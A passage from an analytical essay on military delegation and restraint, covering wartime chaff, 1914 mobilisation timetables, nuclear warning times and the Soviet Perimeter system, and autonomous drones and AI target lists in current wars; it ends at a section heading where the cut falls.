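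By the spring of 1943 the fear of retaliation made much less sense. British planners estimated in June that Germany could send at most 75 to 100 long-range bombers against Britain in a single effort. Bomber Command could send nearly 800. Charles Portal, the head of the air force, reckoned that if both sides had used Window since April, Britain would have saved 230 bombers and Germany 16.

Window was still delayed. In April officials discovered that the available strips were too few and the wrong size, and the chiefs postponed its use until after the invasion of Sicily. On 15 July Herbert Morrison, the minister responsible for civil defence, still worried about what German bombers might do to British cities. Churchill said he would take responsibility himself, and Bomber Command received permission to begin on 23 July.

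The next night, 791 bombers set out for Hamburg and dropped Window on the way. Searchlights swept the sky aimlessly, and radio operators in Britain heard confused German controllers and pilots. Twelve bombers failed to return, or 1.5 per cent of the force, compared with 4.7 per cent in the preceding campaign against the Ruhr. The bombing killed about 1,500 people that night, and more than 30,000 died in Hamburg over the following days.

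The advantage shrank quickly. Within three nights, German controllers were broadcasting a running commentary on the bombers' movements, so that fighter pilots could look for them without close guidance from the ground. By 10 August, German engineers were demonstrating a modified radar that could separate moving aircraft from drifting foil. From 24 July to mid-November, Bomber Command lost 4.1 per cent of its sorties, not much less than before Window. The comparison is rough, because many of the later targets were deeper inside Germany and losses might have risen without Window.

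### Why the restraint held, and why it ended

Britain and Germany had no agreement, did not trust each other, and could not inspect each other's stores. In the delegation game, the main obstacle to restraint is that a state can cheat for a long time before its rival finds out. Neither country could keep its use of chaff secret, because the first user would scatter millions of strips over the enemy's countryside, and the enemy could copy them with foil and scissors. Each side could therefore expect only a brief period as the sole user, and had to compare a war in which both used chaff with one in which neither did.

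When Britain made that comparison in 1942, its defence officials feared losing more than its bombers would gain. By July 1943 Britain stood to save about fourteen bombers for every one Germany would save. Restraint ended because Britain had become better off if both sides used chaff than if neither did, and more trust would not have changed that. A threat of retaliation protects a limit only while both sides have enough to lose, so a shift in military strength can end the limit even if neither side has cheated.

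Inertia also prolonged the restraint. Officials who expected to suffer from German chaff had a strong influence on the decision, while those who expected to benefit were slow to speak up. Some of the delay was simply unreadiness, because usable strips were in short supply. Webster and Frankland credit the German bomber force with a successful bluff, since its threat held back a much stronger enemy for about sixteen months.

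Josef Kammhuber, who commanded the German night fighters, thought the delay had helped the British. According to Weapons and Warfare, he believed German industry could have produced many radars immune to Window if Britain had used it earlier. By July 1943 the factories were too busy, partly with the V-2 rocket. He may have been right, although a defeated commander has reasons to blame industry. If he was right, Britain benefited from holding back a surprise it could use only once, but nobody had delayed Window for that purpose.

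Chaff made the enemy's machines less useful, unlike a weapon that decides faster, and pushed German pilots back towards searching by eye. A slower side might therefore prefer to disrupt a rival's automation rather than match it. But in 1942 both sides held back from using chaff because each depended on radar itself. Two armed forces that rely on the same kind of automation might again share an interest in not disrupting it.

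### What chosen cases can settle

Historians write about weapons that changed a war or failed conspicuously, and seldom about those that armies tried and quietly dropped. Lasting restraint leaves even fewer records. Window is well documented because Britain eventually used it and later opened its files. Hawley mentions reports that Patriot nearly shot down friendly aircraft in 1991, but the near misses attracted little attention, so a list of accidents would date the problem to 2003 instead. We can't use such a sample to estimate how often rivals follow a faster weapon or hold back.

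A single counterexample can still disprove a universal claim. Britain withheld an effective weapon for more than a year while losing hundreds of bombers, so states do not always use an advantage immediately. The Air Force took firing decisions back from Patriot, so delegation can be reversed.

These cases are compatible with the weaker claim that rivals follow when being slower becomes dangerous enough. European armies bought more machine guns after seeing them work in a war between equals, and the Air Force restrained Patriot when it had almost no targets left. A fair test would choose the cases before looking at the results, and include contests in which a rival fell behind and nothing happened. It would also need cases in which one mistake could be final, because neither Britain nor Germany had to decide within minutes whether it was about to lose everything. Britain had three more years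 to respond after Loos, and Germany began to adapt within days of the first Hamburg raid.

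## Mobilisation timetables and nuclear warning time

At the end of July 1914, generals in several European capitals told their governments that a day's delay could lose a war. Seventy years later, a Soviet leader might have had ten minutes before an American missile launched from West Germany arrived. In both periods, governments planned their responses in detail because they expected to have no time to improvise, and the plans then limited their leaders' choices.

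### What a day was worth in 1914

The continental armies kept only part of their strength in uniform, so to mobilise they had to call up reservists, equip them and move them to the frontier by train. Mobilisation made the French and Russian armies about two and a half times as large and the German and Austrian armies nearly three times, according to Stephen Van Evera's lecture notes *The Origins of the First World War, Part I*. Every unit had to catch a set train at a set hour, and The National Archives' *Timetable mobilisation* describes the schedules as too intricate to change once they had begun.

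Van Evera (1984) recounts in *The Cult of the Offensive* that Joseph Joffre told the French cabinet France would lose ten to twelve miles of territory for each day it delayed calling up reservists. Helmuth von Moltke, the German chief of staff, warned Austria-Hungary that every hour of delay made matters worse. The Prussian war minister, Erich von Falkenhayn, was calmer, at least at times, because he thought Germany could start mobilising two or three days after Russia and still finish first.

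Several governments also believed that they or their rivals could mobilise in secret. Russian commanders remembered that Austria-Hungary had mobilised near their border in 1912 without their noticing. But Van Evera finds that in July 1914 governments usually saw signs of a rival's secret measures within 6 to 18 hours and responded within one or two days. A state could therefore gain two to four days at most by starting first. At Joffre's rate, that was worth between 20 and 48 miles.

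The main orders came in this sequence, with most of the times taken from Van Evera. The Italian Army's *Phases of the European diplomatic crisis in summer 1914* covers the first mobilisations, Mental Floss's *France Mobilizes, Germany Declares War on Russia* covers the German ultimatum, and the wartime chronology *On This Day* covers the events of 1 August.

| Date | Orders and messages |
|---|---|
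| 23 July | Austria-Hungary gives Serbia 48 hours to accept its demands |
| 25 July | Serbia and Austria-Hungary begin to mobilise; Russia and France start preliminary measures in secret |
| 27 July | German intelligence concludes that Russia is preparing to mobilise |
| 28 July | Austria-Hungary declares war on Serbia |
| 29 July | Russia orders partial mobilisation, against Austria-Hungary only |
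| 30 July | About 3 a.m.: Germany urges Austria-Hungary to negotiate. 6 p.m.: Russia orders general mobilisation |
| 31 July | 11.45 a.m.: Berlin has reliable news of the Russian order. 1 p.m.: Germany starts preliminary mobilisation. 3.30 p.m.: Germany sends Russia an ultimatum |
| 1 August | 3.40 p.m.: France mobilises. 5 p.m.: Germany mobilises. 7.10 p.m.: Germany declares war on Russia |
| 3–4 August | Germany declares war on France and invades Belgium; Britain enters the war |

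### Did the timetables force the war?

Derrick's talk *Railways and the mobilisation for war in 1914* opens with the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that railway timetables "imposed" the war on Europe's statesmen. Good evidence supports part of this claim. Russia's leaders announced on 28 July that they would mobilise against Austria-Hungary alone. Their generals then told them that no such plan existed, and that improvising one would disrupt the railways so badly that Russia could not mobilise against Germany afterwards. The ministers had to choose between mobilising everywhere and backing down completely.

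Germany's plan left even less room, because it combined mobilisation with an attack. German troops had to seize the Belgian railway junction at Liège before the Belgians could fortify the gaps between its forts or blow up its bridges and tunnels, so the attack had to begin long before mobilisation was complete. Unlike other armies, Germany's could not mobilise and wait at the frontier without abandoning the plan.

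Railway mobilisation plans could leave room for a change of course. Austria-Hungary's planners gave leaders until the fifth day of mobilisation to change their minds about whom to fight. Until then, trains could be stopped or rerouted without losing much time, according to Austria-Forum's *The First World War*. Van Evera suspects that Russian officers never prepared a plan for partial mobilisation because they thought it would be dangerous to use, and that officers in both Russia and Germany exaggerated how hard it was to change course.

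Van Evera blames the generals' faith in attack more than the railway timetables. A day's delay mattered so much to them because they expected a slightly stronger army to win quickly. Fighting soon showed that trenches and machine guns gave defenders the advantage. If the generals had understood this, they could have let a rival mobilise first without much worry. Van Evera concludes that the First World War was pre-emptive only "in some modest measure".

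Marc Trachtenberg goes further in *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), doubting that military schedules overwhelmed leaders who did not know what they were doing. He argues that Russia's ministers hid their preliminary measures because they knew Germany might respond. In his view, they also understood that Germany planned to defeat France while Russia was still assembling its army, and that each day of Russian preparation made this less feasible. The officer who ran Russian mobilisation later wrote that the decisions of 24 July had already settled the matter. Trachtenberg finds this too extreme, but he thinks the Russians knowingly took a large risk.

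Trachtenberg also points out that mobilisation helped to start serious diplomacy. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, had backed Austria-Hungary in the belief that Russia was bluffing. When he learned on 29 July that Russia was mobilising against Austria-Hungary, he reversed himself and, in the middle of the night, told Vienna to negotiate. Russia's general mobilisation then cut the attempt short. Trachtenberg accepts that a settlement might otherwise have been possible, but Bethmann might never have looked for one without the danger of war.

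Some leaders understood the danger better than others. Germany's generals kept the Liège attack so secret that, according to one account in Van Evera's notes, Bethmann did not learn of it until 31 July. He knew that mobilisation would bring war closer, but not that the schedule included an attack on a neutral country.

If Germany's leaders wanted war, more time would have done little to prevent it. Dale Copeland replies to Trachtenberg that Germany preferred a continental war to any settlement because it expected Russia to become too strong within a few years. Moltke had already said in 1912 that if war was unavoidable, the sooner it came the better. Jarausch (1969), in *The Illusion of Limited War*, describes a less deliberate course, in which Bethmann took a "calculated risk" on a local war and lost. Under either interpretation, fear of how much Russia would grow in three years mattered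 at least as much as the prospect of losing three days.

The strongest evidence against Taylor is that governments accepted delays when they had political reasons to. France kept its troops about ten kilometres behind the frontier and put off full mobilisation until Germany had issued its ultimatums. The German government waited on 30 July, partly because Bethmann wanted Russia to look like the aggressor, although its war ministry was indignant about the lost day. The timetables left too little time for diplomacy after the evening of 30 July, but they did not force any government to start mobilising.

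### From days to minutes

Governments in 1914 hoped that mobilising would make their rivals back down. In *War by Time-Table* (1969), Taylor wrote that "the deterrent failed to deter" and that readers who wanted a moral could find a contemporary one there. By then, the United States and the Soviet Union could destroy each other within hours.

An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the two countries. A missile from a submarine near the coast may take 15 or less. The Pershing II, which the US Army began to deploy in West Germany in late 1983, was faster still because it started closer. Its official range *R* was about 1,800 kilometres. Ignoring the curve of the earth and the time under power, a missile that flies this far on the most efficient path is in the air for

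√(2*R*/*g*) = √(2 × 1,800,000 / 9.8) ≈ 606 seconds,

or about ten minutes. For a target 1,000 kilometres away, the answer is seven and a half minutes, close to the six to eight minutes that people often quoted at the time.

Leaders do not get all of this time. Suppose, in round and invented figures, that satellites need 2 minutes to detect and report a launch, officers need 8 to check the report against radar and assess it, reaching the leader takes 3, and sending and carrying out a launch order takes 5. That is 18 minutes, or 10 without the check. The leader then has this long to decide:

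| Incoming missile | Flight time | With the check | Without the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental | 30 min | 12 min | 20 min |
| From a nearby submarine | 15 min | None (3 min short) | 5 min |
| Pershing II | 10 min | None (8 min short) | None |

Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that a president might have six minutes to decide how to respond to a blip on a radar screen. The table also shows that cutting the flight time from 30 minutes to 15 halves the warning time but removes all of the leader's time to decide, unless officers skip the step most likely to catch a false alarm.

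Soviet leaders feared that the Pershing II would be used against them and their command posts. American officials said that the missile could not reach Moscow, but Soviet planners did not believe them. The Pershing II could not have disarmed the Soviet Union, because there were only 108 missiles and most Soviet silos were out of range.

### Launching on warning, or giving permission in advance

A government that fears losing its missiles can launch on warning, which means firing them when sensors indicate an attack, before the enemy's warheads land. How much it gains depends on what would survive if it waited. Suppose a state has 400 warheads in silos and an attack would destroy nine tenths of them. If it has no others, it can retaliate with 40 warheads by waiting or 400 by launching on warning. If it has another 600 warheads safe on submarines, the figures are 640 and 1,000. Launching on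 warning therefore multiplies its retaliation by ten without the submarines, but by only about 1.6 with them.

No one can call back a missile launched on a false alarm. Nuclear forces therefore face what Horowitz and colleagues, following the political scientist Scott Sagan, call the "always-never dilemma". The weapons must always be ready to fire on a valid order but must never fire without one. Any change that makes a quick launch more certain tends to make a mistaken launch more likely. The United States keeps the ability to launch on warning but has not committed to doing so.

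A leader can also save time by giving permission beforehand. In the late 1950s President Eisenhower authorised some senior commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack prevented them from reaching him. British prime ministers write a letter to the commander of each missile submarine, who opens it only if the government appears to have been destroyed. The American arrangement was meant partly for fast-moving attacks, while a British submarine commander can spend days confirming that no one with authority over the weapons has survived.

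If commanders have advance permission to launch nuclear weapons, a human still makes the decision, but not the elected leader. This gives an enemy less to gain from killing the leader. It also lets more people start a nuclear war by misjudging a situation.

### Perimeter, the Soviet "dead hand"

The Soviet Union went further with a system called Perimeter, which entered service in the mid-1980s. It was supposed to guarantee retaliation even if an attack killed the country's leaders. Horowitz and colleagues describe how it worked, according to former Soviet officers:

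1. Someone switched the system on during a crisis.
2. Sensors looked for the light, radiation, shock waves and pressure of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. If they detected one, the system checked whether it could still communicate with the General Staff.
4. If no order to halt arrived within a set time, between about 15 minutes and an hour, the system moved on to retaliation.

In the final step, special rockets would have flown over the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles. Accounts differ on who would have launched those rockets. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on Perimeter, said that the decision passed to a small crew in a deep bunker. He called the system semi-automatic and said that the leadership had rejected a fully automatic version. Other former officials' descriptions suggest a smaller role for such a crew. The dispute may never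 be settled, because the evidence is mostly interviews from after the Cold War. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said that Perimeter was still in service.

Even by Yarynich's account, the crew would have had to act on the machine's output, with no leader to consult. Their role in the decision might have been much like that of the Patriot crews in 2003.

Yet a state may delegate a decision to a machine to give its leaders more time rather than to act faster, as with Perimeter. A leader who trusts the system has less reason to launch on warning, because retaliation will follow even if the alarm is real and the leader dies. The system also waits up to an hour for an order to halt, far longer than a ten-minute decision to launch on warning. The risk then shifts from a leader's rushed decision to an error by the machine. If a nuclear accident on Soviet soil had coincided with a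 communications failure while Perimeter was on, the system might have wrongly detected a successful American attack.

The Soviet government also kept Perimeter secret from the country it was supposed to deter. An American president who did not know about it had no reason to think that killing the Soviet leadership would fail to prevent retaliation.

### The alarm of September 1983

On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the Soviet satellite warning centre near Moscow when a siren went off and a screen showed a missile launch. The system soon reported five American missiles, with the highest level of confidence. Horowitz and colleagues record that Petrov had "a funny feeling" in his gut and put the chance of a real attack at 50 per cent. He told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. The satellites had in fact mistaken sunlight reflected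 from clouds for rocket flames.

Petrov later explained that a real attack was unlikely to begin with only five missiles. The computer could not take the purpose of an attack into account. Ground radar did not confirm the launches, but it could not have done so immediately because the missiles would still have been beyond the horizon.

The case is good evidence that a person can recognise a machine's mistake using knowledge the machine did not have. It is weaker evidence that Petrov prevented a nuclear war. He could not launch anything, and if he had reported an attack, his superiors could still have waited for radar confirmation. Nobody knows what they would have done. The country was tense because Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier and the Pershing IIs were due in Germany within months. Most of the story also comes from Petrov's recollections.

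How far an officer should trust an alarm depends on how likely an attack was before it sounded. Suppose a warning system detects 95 per cent of real attacks and gives a false alarm in one week out of a hundred. In a calm period, when the weekly chance of attack is one in 100,000, an alarm is real about once in a thousand times. In a severe crisis, when the chance is one in ten, the same alarm is real about nine times out of ten. An officer who follows the odds will therefore ignore the alarm in peacetime and believe it in a crisis, when the leader is most likely to act on it and a mistake would do the most harm. This calculation assumes that false alarms do not become more common in a crisis, although both sides then move more forces about.

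An independent check works in both situations. In November 1979 American warning screens showed a training exercise as a real Soviet attack. Officers checked the raw satellite and radar data, found no missiles, and ended the alert within minutes. If a second sensor of a different kind repeats the first sensor's false alarms only once in a hundred times, an alarm from both in the crisis above is real more than 99 per cent of the time. But officers need time to check, and if a missile took only ten minutes to arrive, they would have to choose between checking and responding.

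### How governments bought time

Since the 1960s, governments have tried to give leaders longer to decide, or to reduce what they lose by taking longer:

| Measure | What it changed | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile submarines, from 1960 | Leaders can retaliate days after an attack | In service |
| Washington–Moscow hotline, 1963 | Leaders can ask about an event within minutes | Exists, but little used |
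| INF Treaty, 1987 | Removed the Pershing II and similar missiles | Ended in 2019 |
| Bomber stand-down and reciprocal cuts, 1991 | Crews must load weapons before they can take off | Partly intact |
| Detargeting, 1994 | Crews must enter a target before launch | Never formally withdrawn |
| Pledges of human control, 2022–24 | No change in the time available | Political promises |

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in response to the Cuban missile crisis, when one of Khrushchev's messages took about half a day to reach Kennedy. A hotline can stop an ambiguous event from turning into a crisis, although it cannot slow a missile, and it works only if someone answers. China's defence minister declined an American call after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, and in November 2024 the Kremlin said that the line to Washington was not in use.

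The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991. The ban was relatively easy to verify because it covered whole types of missile. A single Pershing II would have been a breach, so inspectors did not have to establish how either side intended to use its missiles. The treaty restored the warning time that the Pershing II had taken from the Soviet leadership and removed the threat of the Soviet SS-20 to Western Europe.

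The United States left the treaty in August 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile. China had never been a party and had built many missiles of this range, so Asia had them even while the treaty was in force. Russia fired a new one, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro in November 2024, and announced in August 2025 that it no longer felt bound by its own moratorium on deploying them. Missiles with ten-minute flight times are therefore returning to Europe.

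In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush took American bombers off round-the-clock alert, which some had been on since the 1950s, and withdrew most short-range nuclear weapons from overseas. He acted without waiting for a treaty, and Mikhail Gorbachev responded with similar steps eight days later. This was a halt in the sense that forces gave up readiness they already had. A rival could partly verify the change, since satellites can show whether armed bombers are standing by a runway. The United States risked little even if the Soviet Union did nothing in return, because American submarines could still retaliate against an attack.

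Nobody verified the cuts in short-range weapons, and American officials have long accused Russia of not completing them. Russia said in 2023 that it had moved some such weapons to Belarus. But the American bombers stayed off constant alert.

Detargeting, a similar-looking measure, achieved almost nothing. In 1994 Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed to stop aiming missiles at each other's countries, so that a missile fired by accident might land in the ocean. But crews can load a new target very quickly, and Horowitz and colleagues list rapid retargeting among the tasks that command systems have long automated. The other side also cannot see where a missile is aimed, so the promise was as hard to check as any other limit on software.

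### What the pledges of human control cover

The United States promised in 2022 to keep a human in the loop for every action critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made similar commitments. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the two countries' first joint statement of this kind. It did not provide for inspections, define control or set a penalty for a breach.

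Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that every nuclear power would keep to such a line. They cite Perimeter as a precedent and think automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Horowitz and colleagues add a motive unrelated to speed. A ruler who fears a coup might automate nuclear forces so that a few trusted people could control them without relying on the officer corps.

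The pledges may still be sincere. A state with secure weapons gains little from letting a machine decide to launch them, so it gives up little by promising not to. The promise may also reassure an unsure rival, which could help in an assurance game. But the pledges cover only the decision to launch, not the information behind it. A president who approves a launch four minutes after a computer reports an attack has kept the promise. If the computer also selected the evidence and options presented, the president may have had little left to decide.

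### Why a submarine can wait

A submerged missile submarine does not need to launch quickly, because if it survives the first hour of a war, it can retaliate an hour or a week later. An enemy with faster missiles or computers gains nothing from striking first unless it can also find the submarine. This keeps the loss *s* in the delegation game small, so a slower government need not copy its rival's automation. Britain has relied on this since 1969 by keeping at least one such submarine at sea.

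Even if a country's nuclear-armed submarines are perfectly safe, they protect it only against nuclear attack. It may still lose a warship to a missile that the crew was too slow to stop, and it is unlikely to start a nuclear war over the ship. The pressure to automate conventional weapons therefore remains.

It also depends on the submarine staying hidden. Suppose a state has five at sea and an enemy has a 50 per cent chance of finding each one in time to destroy it. If the chances are independent, the enemy finds all five only 3 per cent of the time. If better sensors raise the chance to 90 per cent, it finds them all 59 per cent of the time. A state with only one submarine at sea faces the full 50 or 90 per cent risk. The chances may not be independent, because a method that finds one submarine probably works on the others. In that case, a single breakthrough could take the enemy from finding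 almost none to finding almost all.

Missiles on trucks survive by moving, so both tracking and missile speed help an attacker destroy them. A truck that drives at 40 kilometres an hour can be anywhere within 20 kilometres of its last known position when a 30-minute missile arrives, an area of about 1,260 square kilometres. If one warhead can destroy a truck within 3 kilometres, the attacker needs at least 44 warheads to cover that area. With a ten-minute missile, the area shrinks to 140 square kilometres, and about five warheads could be enough. If the attacker can follow the truck and steer the missile in flight, it needs only one warhead. Roads and hills would change these figures, but a missile three times as fast would still cut the area to about a ninth.

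Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures would defeat attempts to find submarines and mobile launchers with AI, even if a superintelligent machine directed the search. The defender can use decoys, jam sensors or move its forces more often, while the attacker has to find nearly everything at almost the same moment. Fearon's argument seems strong for a large force spread across an ocean but is weaker for a small one. However, Rendall and colleagues point out that the fear of a disarming strike could make a government quick to fire even if such a strike would fail.

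### Missile defences that must decide in seconds

Missile defence may also make governments doubt their second strike. In January 2025 President Trump ordered work on the system now called Golden Dome, and the plans include interceptors in orbit that would hit missiles while their engines are still burning. An intercontinental missile may burn for only three minutes. If detecting and tracking it takes 50 seconds and the interceptor needs 100 seconds to reach it, 30 seconds are left to decide whether to fire. No president could take part in that decision, and an officer could do little more than agree with the computer. In practice, people would have to decide beforehand when the system may fire.

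An interceptor fired on a false alarm wastes money and may hit a satellite or a peaceful space launch, but that is far less serious than launching a nuclear missile by mistake. Automating the defence may therefore be reasonable in itself, but a rival's response can be a problem. Suppose a state expects 40 of its 400 warheads to survive a first strike. If the attacker's defences can stop 40, the state's retaliation fails. If the state instead launches all 400 on warning, 360 get through. Even a defence that could never stop a full attack can therefore give a rival a reason to launch on warning.

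China may be moving toward launch on warning for several reasons, including fear of American precision weapons. The Pentagon reports that China has built hundreds of new silos and is developing the satellites and procedures to launch on warning. China was never part of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, which expired in February 2026 without a successor. The three largest nuclear powers can now add missiles, interceptors and warning systems without any agreed limit, and each has to guess how many of its own weapons would survive an attack by the others.

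## Autonomous weapons in current wars and the attempts to limit them

The nuclear powers' pledges of human control do not cover conventional weapons. How much a machine decides in an attack depends on which part of the attack it performs. In Ukraine, many drones already steer themselves through the last seconds of an attack, and both sides are testing drones that choose their own targets.

### What drones do without their pilots

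NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test of the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, a first-person-view (FPV) drone made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law. The pilot of an FPV drone steers by watching video from its camera. In the test, the pilot selected a car moving along a dirt road and the drone locked on. He then let go of the control stick, and the drone flew to the car by itself. On the battlefield, the pilot decides to attack, and the drone's computer then takes over only the steering for the last 500 metres, which takes 20 seconds at 90 kilometres an hour.

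Final guidance is one of several functions that armed forces now give to machines:

| Function | What the machine does | What a person still does |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Compares the ground with stored images to stay on course | Chooses the destination |
| Recognition | Marks objects that look like military vehicles | Decides which to attack |
| Final guidance | Follows a target after the radio link fails | Chooses the target |
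| Target selection | Chooses what to hit near the destination | Chooses the destination and launches the drone |
| Interception | Tracks an incoming missile or aircraft, and in some modes fires | Chooses the mode |
| Target lists | Suggests people or buildings to attack | Approves each one |

CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews with manufacturers and Ukrainian officials, reports that recognition software once worked at 300 metres and by the end of 2024 worked at an average of one kilometre in combat. Such software can also fail. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked onto an armoured vehicle, then turned away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris.

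Final guidance has spread quickly. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI, about half a per cent of the nearly two million it built that year. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) dates the large-scale use of final guidance on short-range drones to 2025. In spring 2026 larger drones with the same kind of guidance began to hit Russian convoys in a supply zone that reaches about 150 miles behind the front. European armies took 25 years to reach two machine guns per battalion. Final guidance can spread faster because a module costs about $70 and fits drones an army already has.

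Automated target selection has spread much less. DroneXL (2026) reports that a person still picks every target for the Kolibri, a newer Ukrainian drone with The Fourth Law's module. Ukraine has also kept people choosing the targets of its long-range drones, because these drones spend hours over areas where civilians live. This is a halt in the sense that delegation has stopped spreading, at least for now. In October 2026 Ukrainian officials still maintained that people decide when to use lethal force, though developers told Radio Slobodna Evropa that autonomous weapons were getting closer (*Ukrajina testira dronove s umjetnom inteligencijom*, 2026).

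### Jamming and the shortage of soldiers

Ukraine adopted final guidance mainly to counter radio jamming, not to react faster. Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who served with a Ukrainian drone team in late 2024 and early 2025, left disillusioned because jamming so easily cut the link between pilot and drone. A drone that can finish the attack alone is much harder to stop by jamming.

CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful strikes from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. That reduces the average number of drones needed for each hit from between five and ten to fewer than 1.5. This fits CSIS's finding that one or two drones can often do what used to take eight or nine.

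These hit rates come from people who make or use the equipment. DroneXL's *Ukraine’s AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025) gives preliminary data from one brigade, whose hit rate rose from 20 to 80 per cent with The Fourth Law's module. RBC-Ukraine, citing Le Monde, reports that the module's first ten test launches all hit. A weapon that hits 80 per cent of the time would hit ten out of ten in about one test in nine, so that result is compatible with the brigade's figure. Nobody seems to have published a controlled comparison, but the improvement is probably real, because both armies are buying more such drones.

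Ukraine also has fewer soldiers than Russia and wants to keep them out of direct combat. CSIS reports that people can learn to use the autonomous functions in half an hour to a day, while flying a drone by hand used to take extensive practice. Drones that need no pilot would save more labor, because one team could launch six of them in turn, while six manually controlled drones attacking together need six pilots.

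Jamming and a shortage of pilots can produce the loss *s* in the delegation game even when neither side is faster, because a side whose drones miss is worse off however quickly its pilots decide. Much of the pressure to automate in Ukraine would therefore remain under an agreement to slow down.

Jamming does not always lead militaries to delegate control to software. The Institute for the Study of War notes that both sides had trouble with machine learning in 2024 and early 2025, and turned to making more drones that trail a fibre-optic cable. Jammers cannot affect the signal in the cable, so the pilot keeps control until impact, although the cable limits the drone's range and can snag.

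Whether disruption discourages automation also depends on the method. Chaff made German pilots rely less on machines, but radio jamming attacks the connection between a person and a machine, so it gives the enemy a reason to make the machine work without the person.

### The Zaporizhzhia strike of 6 July 2026

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone called a Molniya killed a 19-year-old student and two men, aged 41 and 48, at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. According to a New York Times investigation summarised in Meduza's *NYT* (2026), Ukrainian investigators believe that an operator programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station, where it was meant to pick its own final target, such as propane tanks. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) describes the deaths as the first of their kind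 that Ukraine has documented.

The investigators have good evidence that nobody was steering the drones. They had cameras but no antennas, and none of the six or so in the group was transmitting by radio. But a drone without an antenna might be flying to a fixed point, as cruise missiles have done for decades. The evidence that it could choose a target comes from a minicomputer inside it, an Nvidia Jetson Orin that costs a few hundred dollars. The Russians had not encrypted it, and Ukrainian experts said its code revealed the kinds of targets the drone had learned to recognise.

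New York Times reporters photographed Nvidia modules in the wreckage of two other drones. Their article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people, so readers must rely on Ukrainian officials' account of what its computer contained. Ukraine has an interest in portraying Russian weapons as uncontrolled, although the officials did let the reporters examine similar drones.

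The deaths are weak evidence of how well the drone chose its target. According to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), which also relies on the New York Times, the drone crashed into a wall while trying to reach the petrol station, and the debris killed the three. A person had already sent the explosive drone to a place where civilians buy fuel, but if this account is right, the drone did not select the three people who died and may never have hit what it did select.

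Speed does not explain this delegation either, because a petrol station does not move and an operator could have marked the propane tanks on a photograph days in advance. Leaving the final choice of target to the drone let the Russians avoid jamming and send several drones at once.

Ukraine says that Russia has tested such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, says Ukraine is also testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently. Nobody has reported deaths from these systems.

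It may have gone further two years earlier. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes a test near Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024, in which ten drones reportedly cut their radio links, searched for Russian soldiers and killed them without anyone approving the targets. The source is Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer with a product to promote. He told New Scientist that "we just launch it and we know everything will be dead", according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test. CSIS, whose research covers the same year, found no full autonomy on the battlefield, though it could have missed one secret trial.

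Even if his account is accurate, the successful test did not quickly lead to widespread use. Small Wars Journal argues that once such a weapon proves effective, others will feel pressure to copy it and reversing course will be extremely difficult. That may be right, but rivals can respond only to weapons they know about, and this test stayed secret for two years.

### Target lists and the time spent on approval

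Software can also speed up a war by suggesting more targets for people to approve than they could find themselves. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported, from interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, that a program called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war in Gaza. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was male. The officers said the program was wrong about 10 per cent of the time. The Israeli army denied that it used AI to identify militants and said the software was a database that helps analysts compare sources.

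If the officers' figures are right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were listed by mistake, and checking the target's sex would not have caught any of the men among them. Checking each name for 20 seconds takes about 206 hours in total. Ten minutes per name would take about 6,200 hours, which forty officers could complete in a month. According to +972, the army often attacked these people at home, so there was probably time to check many of them for longer. On this evidence, approval became a formality because commanders wanted more targets, not because the enemy's speed required it.

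The American equivalent is the Maven Smart System. Bloomberg reported in February 2024 that an operator could approve up to 80 targets an hour with it, compared with 30 without it. Bloomberg also reported that soldiers correctly identified tanks 84 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for the software, and less than 30 per cent for the software in snow. The software may have improved in the nearly three years since then. The approval rates alone do not show whether operators saved time on searching for targets, which would be harmless, or on checking them.

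Small Wars Journal writes that in current American practice, including the recent war with Iran, AI may help to find and rank targets while a person keeps the final decision. How often that person rejects a target is a better test of the decision than how long it takes. If a program is wrong about one target in ten and its operators reject one in a hundred, they approve at least nine tenths of its mistakes.

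### The case for keeping a soldier's judgement

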